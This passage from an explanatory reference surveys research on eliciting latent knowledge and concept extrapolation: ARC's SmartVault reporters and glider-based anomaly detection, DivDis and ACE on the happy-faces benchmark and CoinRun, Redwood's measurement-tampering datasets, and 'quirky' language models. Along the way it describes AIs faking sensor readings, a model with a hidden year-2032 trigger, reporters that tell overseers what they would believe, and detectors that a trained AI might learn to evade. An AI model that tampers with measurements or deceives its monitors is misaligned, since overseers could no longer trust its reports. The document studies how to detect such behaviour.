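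For larger questions, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sketches a chain of delegation rather than asking the AI how good a future is. A person asks questions with clear answers, such as whether she will have eaten and whether anyone will have harmed her, and uses the answers to choose which possible version of herself tomorrow she trusts most. That version chooses the next, and so on, until some later delegate is wise enough to judge the AI's action. If this works, people who have had time to think decide how to extend splintered concepts. The scheme assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy, and that an AI can predict their judgements well enough to act on them.

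Each change of model would require finding the reporter again. A direct translator refers to specific parts of one predictor. For example, it might check whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, which would be meaningless in a different network. A human simulator reads only the predicted footage, so it can keep working when everything else changes. Christiano and colleagues tried to exploit this difference by penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The breaker responded with a human simulator that also checks which predictor it is reading and deliberately gives nonsense if it is not the expected one. This check adds little complexity when the predictor is simple to describe.

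So if an agent goes through an ontological crisis and its old reporter still gives sensible answers under the new physics, the reporter may have been a human simulator all along. The designers can train a new reporter on the same labelled scenes, since these are about vaults and diamonds rather than any particular network. But each retraining brings back the original tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. If training picked the direct translator 95% of the time, independently at each step, the chance of picking it every time through ten changes of model would be about 60% (this reference's own arithmetic).

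Some changes might not be visible from outside. A predictor could build a small special-purpose model while working on a single forecast, and that model could contain its own knowledge. ARC's solution would then have to run inside the predictor, once for each forecast. Christiano and colleagues point out that this need not be slow if finding a reporter takes little computation compared with building the model. They had only rough ideas about how to get the predictor to look for a direct translator while making a forecast.

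### Gliders and the reasons for correlations

In its later approach, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) defines a concept by the reason that certain observations go together, instead of trying to choose between complete reporters. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains this with a *glider*, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square down and one to the right every four steps.

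Some imaginary scientists don't know the game's rules and have two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of time steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suppose that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider. They also train a model to predict the sensor readings. The model happens to work by filling a large grid at random and running the game.

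The next step is to explain the correlation from the model's own workings. An argument that assumes all cells are independent implies no correlation. A better argument is that a glider appears by chance at about 0.004% of starting positions and often meets nothing on its way, in which case it sets off A and, 100 steps later, B. The scientists can use this to test a new case. If a glider appeared and nothing got in its way, the pattern was due to a glider. They don't need to recognise the five cells, provided a program can carry out the test.

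Other causes also produce a few of these patterns, and somebody could build a machine to fool the sensors. So the scientists require an explanation to account for, say, 99.9% of the correlation in the training data. A program then looks for an explanation that meets this standard but doesn't cover the new case. If the program finds one, it flags the case as possibly not a glider. It flags fake gliders because an explanation that leaves them out still covers nearly all of the training data.

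In the vault, a real diamond on the pedestal would play the glider's role. Even if people didn't know how a thief had faked the picture, the usual explanation for such pictures would not cover it. This approach avoids asking what a person would believe, which seems to me a clear improvement over the regularizers.

The post acknowledges two serious difficulties. A "glider gun", a pattern that keeps producing gliders, makes real gliders in a way that was absent from training. The program would flag them, so it would detect anomalies more than gliders. ARC proposes looking for the *latest* common cause of the two readings, which is the passing glider itself rather than whatever made it, but was unsure whether this would work. The test could also flag everything, because a program can pick some irrelevant fact that is true now and was rare in training, and offer an explanation restricted to cases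 without it. ARC hopes to rule out explanations that include such a fact but make no use of it. This closely resembles the problem with "grue", since both require excluding a gratuitous exception.

The post applies the same test to strawberries. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should count, although this also depends on the remedy for glider guns. An atom-by-atom replica should not, because its colour, taste and seeds occur together because of a copying machine rather than for the usual reason. ARC first considered this result a bug but later decided it was right. By the same standard, an AI that killed someone and replaced her with a perfect copy would not have moved her.

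This standard is sensible for guarding things that already exist, but it seems poor for the diamond maximizer, whose whole purpose is to make diamonds. If every diamond in the training data came out of the ground, the program might flag a diamond made in a factory. The remedy for glider guns might help, because the same carbon lattice makes both mined and factory-made diamonds hard and sparkling. Without that remedy, an agent guided by this test would have a reason to dig for diamonds but not to make them (this reference's own inference).

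### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

Defining a concept by the reasons for a correlation requires a way to find those reasons in a real neural network, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been working mainly on that. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. One motivation is to catch rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests would probably never reveal this, but analyzing the network's workings might.

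This work rests on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. It says that for every kind of network, some method can estimate average behaviour from the network's parameters, without relying on samples, and do at least as well as sampling on typical random networks of that kind. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, reports a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random parameters. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the account calls ideas for finding that structure half-baked.

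Detecting when a good result has the wrong cause, as in the glider test, is now called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. The same account lists it as an optional part of the plan, "mostly on the back burner". According to that account, nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to. Both halves of ontology identification therefore depend on progress in finding explanations.

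Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that explaining a regularity should still help to define training objectives in terms of the regularity's cause, but that ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. His plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding that out within a year.

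These odds are modest, even though they come from the person with the most reason to be optimistic. In its 2021 report, ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. It now has a clearer account of what a solution would need, but it still has no method for training a reporter that it expects to work in the worst case.

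### The five questions

In the SmartVault, the owner and the AI have different models from the start. A problem arises when the AI's plans depend on something that only its own model contains, even if neither model changes. Imitative generalization would change the human model, which risks losing the concepts that people want to ask about.

People can look at every number in the predictor and still not know which ones concern the diamond. Their own model is not written down, but they can express it by labelling scenes.

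The problem is to find how the two models are related. Christiano and colleagues assume a correct translation exists, because both models make good predictions about the same world, but they admit they can't say precisely what the translation should do or why it should exist.

ARC excludes cases where there is no right answer about the concept, so in every remaining case the diamond either is or isn't on the pedestal.

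A method succeeds if, for any form of predictor, the reporter never gives an answer that is clearly worse than another given the information in the predictor. Training the reporter must also require few extra resources.

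## Happy faces and CoinRun: training for several extensions at once

ARC's two reporters fit the labels on the easy set equally well, but ordinary training produces only one of them. Researchers working with much simpler systems have tried training for several answers at once and letting a person choose between them. Armstrong's approach to splintered goals also needs several candidates. Tests on photographs and a video game give some idea of how well this kind of training works.

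### Smiles and printed words

The photographs come from *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, released by Aligned AI, where Armstrong works on concept extrapolation. Each shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" printed on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries "HAPPY" and every other face carries "SAD". A network trained on these images in the usual way may well learn to classify them by the word, which is more prominent than the expression. It would then classify a smiling face marked "SAD" as sad. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted to recognise emotions or read text, and the labelled images fit both aims.

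An algorithm also receives a second set of images, which contains all four combinations of face and word but has no labels. It has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. Nobody tells it what the two features are or which images contain a conflict. The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict, and the task gets harder as this rate falls.

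Aligned AI used two measures of success, the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are right about more than 90% of test images and the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%. The baseline is about 75% rather than 50%. For example, two copies of a classifier that only reads the word would be right about the word every time and about the expression half the time, averaging 75% (this reference's own arithmetic). Aligned AI reported 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and 90.3% on the second measure. These are good scores, but Aligned AI obtained them on its own benchmark with an algorithm it had not yet published.

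One commenter thought the task had more to do with clustering than with unfamiliar situations. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, match two of them to the labelled images, and assign the other two in both possible ways. The commenter didn't expect this to win the contest, but it would produce both classifiers without any theory of how goals extend. The objection seems right about this benchmark, where the unlabelled images already contain every combination.

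Another commenter asked what would stop contestants from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only faces and the other only words. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it would use the contestants' own knowledge of which features matter. The first commenter pointed out that someone buying a safety product would want that kind of knowledge built in. Aligned AI agreed, and described the benchmark as a toy model of software that would monitor a deployed system and detect unexpected splintering after the engineers had done their work.

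### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin, the only source of reward, while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the original experiment, in which the coin was at the right end of every training level and at a random place in each test level. The trained agent could still get through the test levels, but it tended to miss the coin and continue to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

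*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the failure and shows that a little more variety in training can prevent it. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. A designer who foresees the ambiguity can therefore remove it easily, so training for several extensions matters when nobody has foreseen it.

The usual score is the share of test levels in which the agent gets the coin. This score can be misleading, because an agent that just runs to the right will hit many coins on the way.

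### Two heads on one network

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method called DivDis, which trains one neural network with two or more *heads*. The heads share most of the network, but each has its own final layer and gives its own answer. At each training step, the network receives a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones. Training pushes every head towards the correct labels on the first batch. On the second, it pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer carries no information about another's. The quantity to minimise is

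Σᵢ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the i-th head and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are the designer's choice. L_label is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers on labelled images. L_MI is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, D(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ)p(ŷⱼ)). D is the same divergence that de Blanc used, and it is zero when the answers are independent. The optional term L_reg keeps a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image.

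Requiring the heads' answers to be independent prevents one head from learning to reverse the other's answer on every unlabelled image, since its answers would then be perfectly predictable from the other's. Rewarding opposite answers would be simpler, but it would allow this reversal, which leaves both heads relying on the same feature.

Independence is the right target only at some mix rates, however. Suppose half the unlabelled photographs show smiles, half carry "HAPPY", and face and word conflict in half of them. A perfect face classifier and a perfect word classifier are then independent, with zero mutual information. If face and word conflict in only 10% of the images, the same two classifiers have a mutual information of 0.37, compared with 0.69 for two identical heads. To reduce it to zero while each still calls half the images happy, the heads would have to disagree on half the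 images. On at least 40% of the images, one head would then be wrong even though face and word agree (this reference's own calculation). The loss term for the labelled data discourages such errors, so it now opposes the term for independence.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes D-BAT, a method developed at the same time, which instead trains an ensemble of classifiers to differ as much as possible on the new data. This suits a mix rate of 100%.

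Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published Aligned AI's own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). It asks for disagreement only where the heads already disagree most. The designer supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, for example 10%. With 1,000 unlabelled images and two heads, the program picks the 50 images that head 1 is most likely to call sad while head 2 calls them happy, and the 50 that are most likely to go the other way. It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently and leaves the other 900 images out of the loss. If 0 stands for "sad" and 1 for "happy", the loss on the unlabelled images is

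(1/k₀₁) Σ [ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂)] + (1/k₁₀) Σ [ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂)].

The first sum runs over the k₀₁ images in the first group, and the second over the k₁₀ images in the second group. θ₁ and θ₂ are the two heads' parameters, and ℓ(y | x, θ) is the usual penalty, which shrinks as a head assigns more probability to answer y for image x. In practice, the program makes this selection within each small batch of images, and the bound rises gradually from zero. The heads differ slightly at the start, and training amplifies the difference.

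If the bound is no higher than the true mix rate, the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible loss. If the bound is 50% and the true rate is 10%, then out of 1,000 images, the classifiers must disagree about 400 that contain no conflict to minimize the loss. These forced disagreements are like the exceptions in "count red objects, except for this one", which Armstrong wanted to exclude as unnatural. ACE also guards against them by training the classifiers to give confident answers, which pushes the boundary between "happy" and "sad" into gaps between clusters of images. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in such gaps too. This is plausible for smiles and printed words, but less obviously true of a concept like "safe".

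### Choosing a head

To choose between the heads once they differ, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, where one labelled picture of a cow in a desert would be enough to choose. Aligned AI points out that this uses a person's time better than asking about each strange image separately, because the answer also settles what the original labels meant.

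In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman illustrate the choice by recreating an old and probably untrue story about a tank detector. They trained a network on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days, and it learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled photographs to produce a second classifier, and the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show which one detected tanks. They show example pictures but give no accuracy figures.

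*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why an ordinary network that requests help whenever it is uncertain can't replace the extra heads. A network that has learned the wrong feature also bases its confidence on that feature, so it can be confidently wrong about exactly the images that would expose the mistake. For example, a network that relies only on the written word would not request help with a frowning face marked "HAPPY".

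### Results with images and text

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on existing datasets after removing every labelled example that would have separated the two features. In the Waterbirds dataset, they kept only water birds on water and land birds on land. The CelebA task in the table is to tell whether a celebrity's mouth is slightly open, with lipstick as the misleading feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to work out how two sentences are related, and words like "never" are the misleading feature. The scores show each method's accuracy on the combination of features it handles worst.

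| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

Group DRO gives extra weight to the groups of examples on which a network performs worst. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it was bound to do badly here, because the labelled data no longer contained any of those groups. Two separately trained networks are a more informative comparison. Choosing the better one in the same way gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so most of the gain comes from training the heads to differ rather than from the extra labels. DivDis did worse than Group DRO on one of four CelebA tasks, scoring 67.1% against 83.7%.

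The method also reached 90.4% accuracy on tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, against 86.7% for the best of the other methods tested. It helped less with chest X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Many of these X-rays show patients who already have a chest drain, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without one, DivDis raised the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues had also chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because they already knew that drains were the problem.

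Separating more than two features is harder still. In one test, each image combined four small pictures, and the labels fitted all four equally well. With four heads, DivDis produced a classifier that was 99.4% accurate on the easiest feature, a handwritten digit, but its best classifier for the hardest, a photograph of an object, reached only 53.4%. Guessing would give 50%, and a network trained directly on the photograph reached 68.7%. So the list of candidates can leave out a feature that is hard to learn, and that feature may be the one the designer meant.

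Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) criticised DivDis and D-BAT more broadly in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They found that both methods depend heavily on the make-up of the unlabelled data, and that each can do badly when that make-up falls outside a certain range, which differs between the methods. They also found that diversity alone is not enough for good generalisation, and that adding more heads doesn't fix these problems.

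The ACE experiments of 2025 confirm the first of these findings and partly address it. Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and each got worse as the mix rate moved away from that value. ACE with a lower bound of 10% beat every other method at a mix rate of 10%, although its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it beat the others at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. A designer who guesses the mix rate too high or too low will therefore still get worse results. Daniels and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the mix rate without labels, from changes in the loss on held-out data, which would make the guess less risky.

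ACE's developers produced these results. In the comparison, they used the true test labels to match heads to features, so the scores measure whether the right classifier is among the candidates, not whether a person would pick it.

### The agent that went back for the coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied an early version of ACE to the video game of that name. They first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps with the coin always at the right. The ACE agent had the same kind of training, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, saving its first 50 steps in each and receiving no rewards. The algorithm compared these new situations with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one that matched getting to the right end and one that matched getting the coin.

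The researchers then built two agents. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidates. For the other, a person would choose between two pictures, each showing something that one candidate scores highly. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen function as its reward. The researchers tested the trained agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
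|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent. That figure compares each agent's lead over one that simply moves right, which is 16.2 percentage points for ACE and 3.6 for the standard agent. ACE got the coin in about 13 more levels out of every 100 than the standard agent did, but still missed it in 28. The paper has no agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to tell how many of those failures come from a faulty idea of the goal and how many from monsters and lava.

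Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had practice in the new kind of level. That practice probably explains little of the difference, since 100,000 steps is a tiny fraction of 200 million. The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the goal itself had changed. In one level, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turns back to get the coin.

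The prudent agent tests Armstrong's idea that an AI can often follow a mixture of candidate goals. It beat the standard agent, but asking a person added another 6.3 points. One possible reason (this reference's own suggestion) is that touching the coin ends a level in the original version of the game. To satisfy both candidate goals, an agent may therefore have to pass the coin, reach the right end and come back, which exposes it to more danger.

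### Which features come apart

On AXRP, Armstrong drew a more general lesson from this work. His example is a dataset of images that each contain two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the labelled images, both digits are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any part of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, is enough to tell the two classes apart, so hundreds of possible classifiers fit the labels. If many of the unlabelled images show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful features are "top" and "bottom". If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features vary independently, and the algorithm should find those.

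So the unlabelled data determine which extensions the algorithm considers, a role that the refined world model has in Armstrong's theory. Relying on the unlabelled data is convenient because the algorithm can ignore the countless distinctions that make no difference to those images. But suppose the designer cares about the top digit, and the unlabelled images only separate left halves from right halves. The heads will probably become a "left" classifier and a "right" classifier, and a person choosing between them can only pick the less bad one (this variation on the example is this reference's own).

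The data also have to exist already. Armstrong described the happy faces as a toy model of an AI that learns to change the text on its images to earn more reward. Images with conflicting features would appear only after the AI had gained that ability, and a powerful system could do damage before anyone retrained it. Aligned AI hopes eventually to detect an ambiguity from a single image, or even from one the system predicts, but none of the results above comes close to that.

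*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a successor to D-BAT that doesn't need a separate set of unlabelled data. That makes such methods easier to use, but something still has to determine which features to separate. There are also theoretical limits, at least for the related problem of learning from labelled data collected in several environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses a number γ to measure how differently the environments disturb the misleading correlation. When γ is zero, the right feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. When γ is positive and the disturbances are varied enough, a learner can recover the feature. In one class of problems, the amount of data it needs is proportional to 1/γ², so a few very different environments can help more than many similar ones.

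A person also has to be able to tell which candidate is right, which is easy when one picture shows a coin and the other a wall. In the SmartVault, footage of a real diamond looks the same as footage of a good fake, so showing the owner the most disputed scene would not help her. Researchers have still used the same methods to look for tampering.

### The five questions

Both test beds give the machine new combinations of familiar things. The designers already knew that a smile differs from a printed word and a coin from a wall, but their training data did not reflect these differences.

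People can compare the candidates by what they do, without reading the network's internal model. Lee and colleagues also used heat maps showing which part of an image each head relies on. On images that pair a digit with a photograph, the two heads agreed on the label but focused on different halves, so a person could choose between them from a single training image.

The old situations are a subset of the new ones, and the pixels mean the same thing in both, so the change is the mildest kind of refinement, similar to Armstrong's example of the repainted car. The methods don't address a change like the move from atoms to quantum fields, where the system needs new terms for things it could already represent.

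The designers know the right way to extend each goal, but the labelled data do not include it, so a person has to supply one more piece of information.

Success with the photographs means one accurate classifier for each feature that people recognise, and in CoinRun it means collecting coins. Both are measured by average performance over many cases, which is a much lower standard than ARC's.

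## Tampered measurements and quirky language models: reporting what a model knows

ARC's SmartVault is a thought experiment, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a small version of it in code. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four datasets in which several measurements can be wrong together, so that a bad outcome looks good. A language model learns to predict the measurements, as ARC's predictor learns to predict footage. The task is then to distinguish real successes from fake ones, using what the model has learned.

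### A diamond with three sensors

In the first dataset, the vault is a Python list that starts with a "Diamond" object in it. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, which may add objects, remove them or alter the program. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include "Diamond". In one example of tampering, the protector rewrites the shine and printed-contents measurements so that they always report a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, but an equally hard rock stays behind, so the hardness measurement doesn't change.

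Roger and colleagues built 5,000 *trusted* training examples from 29 simple code templates that never produce false sensor readings, so the measurements are also correct labels. Another 20,000 *untrusted* examples also draw on 76 harder templates. In 40% of the untrusted examples, the diamond is there and all three sensors show it. In 10%, all three show a diamond that is gone. In 35%, no sensor shows a diamond, and in the remaining 15%, the readings conflict. The detection methods can use all the measurements but not the correct labels for the untrusted examples.

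The other datasets have the same structure.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Code from simple templates |
| Generated stories | The AI in a story meets its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Simply written stories from a narrow set of prompts |
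| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three signs that somebody edited the text because it met the condition | A restricted set of conditions |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Whether it passes each test | Programs of at most four lines |

In the last dataset, an incorrect function can pass its tests even though nobody tampers with them in the ordinary sense. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

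### Learning from fakes that fail

Most of the methods add a *probe* to the trained language model, a simple classifier that turns the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally) into a score. Roger and colleagues evaluate the methods by AUROC, the probability that a random real success scores higher than a random fake. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

The best method on most of the datasets uses failed attempts to fake the measurements. If the hardness sensor reports a diamond and the shine sensor doesn't, something has probably interfered with the measurements. Roger and colleagues train a probe to separate such inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then apply it to cases where every sensor reports a diamond. They hope that successful and failed fakes look similar inside the model.

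The alternatives rest on other guesses. *Dirtiness probing* separates trusted successes from untrusted ones, in case fakes look stranger than real diamonds. *Probing after concept erasure* removes information about whether all the sensors agree that the diamond is there, then trains a probe on what is left. *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model but leaves out untrusted apparent successes when training it on the overall verdict.

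On the diamond dataset, the two best methods were the probe trained on failed fakes, with an AUROC of 0.93, and dirtiness probing, with 0.91. Roger and colleagues' text describes a wide gap between such scores and those of a probe trained on the hidden truth, but their summary table shows a narrow one. Performance was similar on code from templates that the model had never seen. Exclusion fine-tuning reached 0.89, but using only half of the procedure reached 0.90, so the theory behind it probably doesn't explain its success.

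The other datasets were harder. On the stories, a probe trained on the trusted labels alone did worse than guessing, because it tended to give fakes the higher score. The probe trained on failed fakes did best but was still much worse than a probe trained on the truth, which was almost perfect. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. Programs can pass some tests and fail others because of ordinary mistakes, so an inconsistent result is weak evidence of anything like tampering.

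Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting knowledge in general, because clumsy tampering tends to leave evidence, while clumsy honest work simply fails. The measurements can agree either because a diamond is present or because of a trick, and they also hope to exploit this difference. This is the idea behind ARC's glider test, and they credit ARC for it.

Both arguments need several measurements, or one rich measurement such as a video. A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood's forum post on the work, objected that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks we would give to very capable systems. The post's example is an AI that runs a power plant, where instruments can check whether the plant generates electricity or just buys and resells it. The method seems well suited to that task,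 but much less so to research whose value nobody can judge for years.

All the fakes came from Redwood's templates and prompts. No system was trying to get past the detector, and Roger and colleagues list this as a limitation. An AI trained against such a detector might learn to produce fakes that it misses.

### Alice, Bob and the answer a model doesn't give

Redwood's datasets leave some doubt whether a model that predicts the sensor readings also represents the outcome. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues reduced this doubt by teaching their models the right answers. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model should answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic mistakes when it contains Bob.

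Bob's mistakes follow rules. He accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 25 + 31 = 66 true. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers as if asked about the eastern hemisphere.

In the main test, the trusted labels cover only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each set. A probe trained on these labels then has to find the right answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's questions. Difficulty depends on the subject. Additions are harder when the smaller number is large, and questions about cities are harder when the city is small.

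Mallen and colleagues point out that the probe could learn from these labels to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same for Alice. This is a small version of the problem with ARC's two reporters, which also fit their training data equally well. Here, Bob's rule takes the place of a deceived human's judgement.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the results depended on which layer the probe was attached to. Probes on the middle layers usually still found the correct answer in Bob's contexts, while probes on later layers were less predictable and sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer at which a probe achieves at least 95% of the best improvement over guessing on questions like those it was trained on. This rule requires no labels from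 Bob's contexts.

They report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On average, a probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, which is the floor, and a probe tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best method scored 0.79.

| Probe | Gap recovered after training on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered after training on all questions |
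|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% | – |
| Difference in means | 69% | – |
| Logistic regression | 68% | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% | – |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 54% | 15% |
| Contrastive clustering (CRC) | 54% | 36% |

A contrast pair is the same question followed once by each possible answer. The first five methods learn from labels, while CCS and CRC look for structure in contrast pairs. CCS, for instance, searches for a feature that gives a claim and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Both methods need labels only to establish which end of the feature means "true".

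In these experiments, adding questions that nobody can answer to the training data made CCS and CRC much worse, even though the ability to learn from such questions is what makes unsupervised methods attractive for ELK. Mallen and colleagues conclude that being unsupervised brings no direct benefit, although CCS and CRC usefully tend not to follow the model's output. Both methods are also sensitive to wording. For one model, Mistral 7B, mixing question styles cut the share recovered by CCS from 67% to −1%, but cut that of the best supervised method only from 87% to 83%.

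Results also varied widely between subjects around the average of 75%. The best method recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres and for the sentiment of reviews, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. When the probe was trained on questions of every difficulty, the best average rose to 89%.

Mallen and colleagues also tested a detector that only flags unusual activations, and it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, points out in its *mad research update* that the detector could have done this by picking up the name. The group has since made a harder version with many names in Alice's role and many in Bob's.

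These results are good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one, but weaker evidence about how easy that answer would be to find in other systems. The quirky models learned to give the right answer whenever Alice's name appeared, which may have kept that answer unusually easy to find. Bob's rules are also far simpler than the model of human reasoning inside ARC's human simulator.

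### Two heads in the vault

In the vault example, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" agree on every trusted case, so a reporter could learn either feature. Goals splinter in the same way, so training for disagreement might produce a reporter for each feature. Daniels and colleagues tried this on Redwood's diamond and story datasets, using their own method, ACE, and the earlier DivDis. They used the trusted examples as labelled data and the untrusted ones as unlabelled data, and discarded the untrusted measurements, which Redwood's best method needs.

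Ideally, one head would learn whether the diamond is there and the other whether all the sensors show it. In these datasets, tampering can make a missing diamond look present but never the reverse, so Daniels and colleagues trained ACE's heads to disagree in that direction only. The head that outputs "no" when the two disagree is therefore the one that tracks the diamond, and it can be identified without anyone labeling the disputed cases.

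Redwood's probe for failed fakes was still the best method, with an average AUROC over eight runs of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds and did much better than the simple baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. Daniels and colleagues give Redwood's original results for the same probe as 0.95 and 0.86. They caution against comparing their figures with Redwood's because they are unsure why the probe did better in their runs.

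This result supports the idea that a method for splintered goals can help with ELK. ACE nearly matched a specialised method on the diamonds while using less information, and it might still work against a system whose fakes never fail, where Redwood's probe would have nothing to learn from. However, the dishonest feature in this test is just "all the sensors show a diamond". A human simulator would also take account of the actions and of everything a person knows about how vaults work.

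### When the honest reporter is not on the list

The method needs unlabelled cases in which the two features differ, and a fair idea of how many there are. Daniels and colleagues set ACE's minimum disagreement rate at 10% of cases, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes. If fakes had been much rarer, that setting would have forced the heads to disagree about scenes in which the sensors were right. Their way of estimating the rate without labels depends on a cutoff they chose using the true rates and test results, and they call it ad hoc.

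Roger and colleagues suggest getting more examples of tampering by having people stage partial fakes or by training a copy of the AI to tamper in a safer setting. The detectors also work on predicted measurements, so nobody has to carry out a dangerous plan to examine it. This makes a shortage of fakes less of an obstacle, though the examples may still omit tricks that only a more capable system would find.

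A larger number of candidates is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenes contain crude fakes that fool a casual viewer but not an expert, and 20 contain subtle fakes that fool both (this reference's own example). One of ACE's heads learns to answer like the casual viewer. If the other head learns the truth, the two disagree about 120 scenes, and if it learns to answer like the expert, they disagree about 100. With a setting of 10%, ACE requires only 100 disagreements, so both solutions reach the lowest possible loss. The loss therefore again fails to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, which now simulates an expert. A setting of 12% would favor the direct translator, but to choose it the designer would have to know how many fakes no expert can detect.

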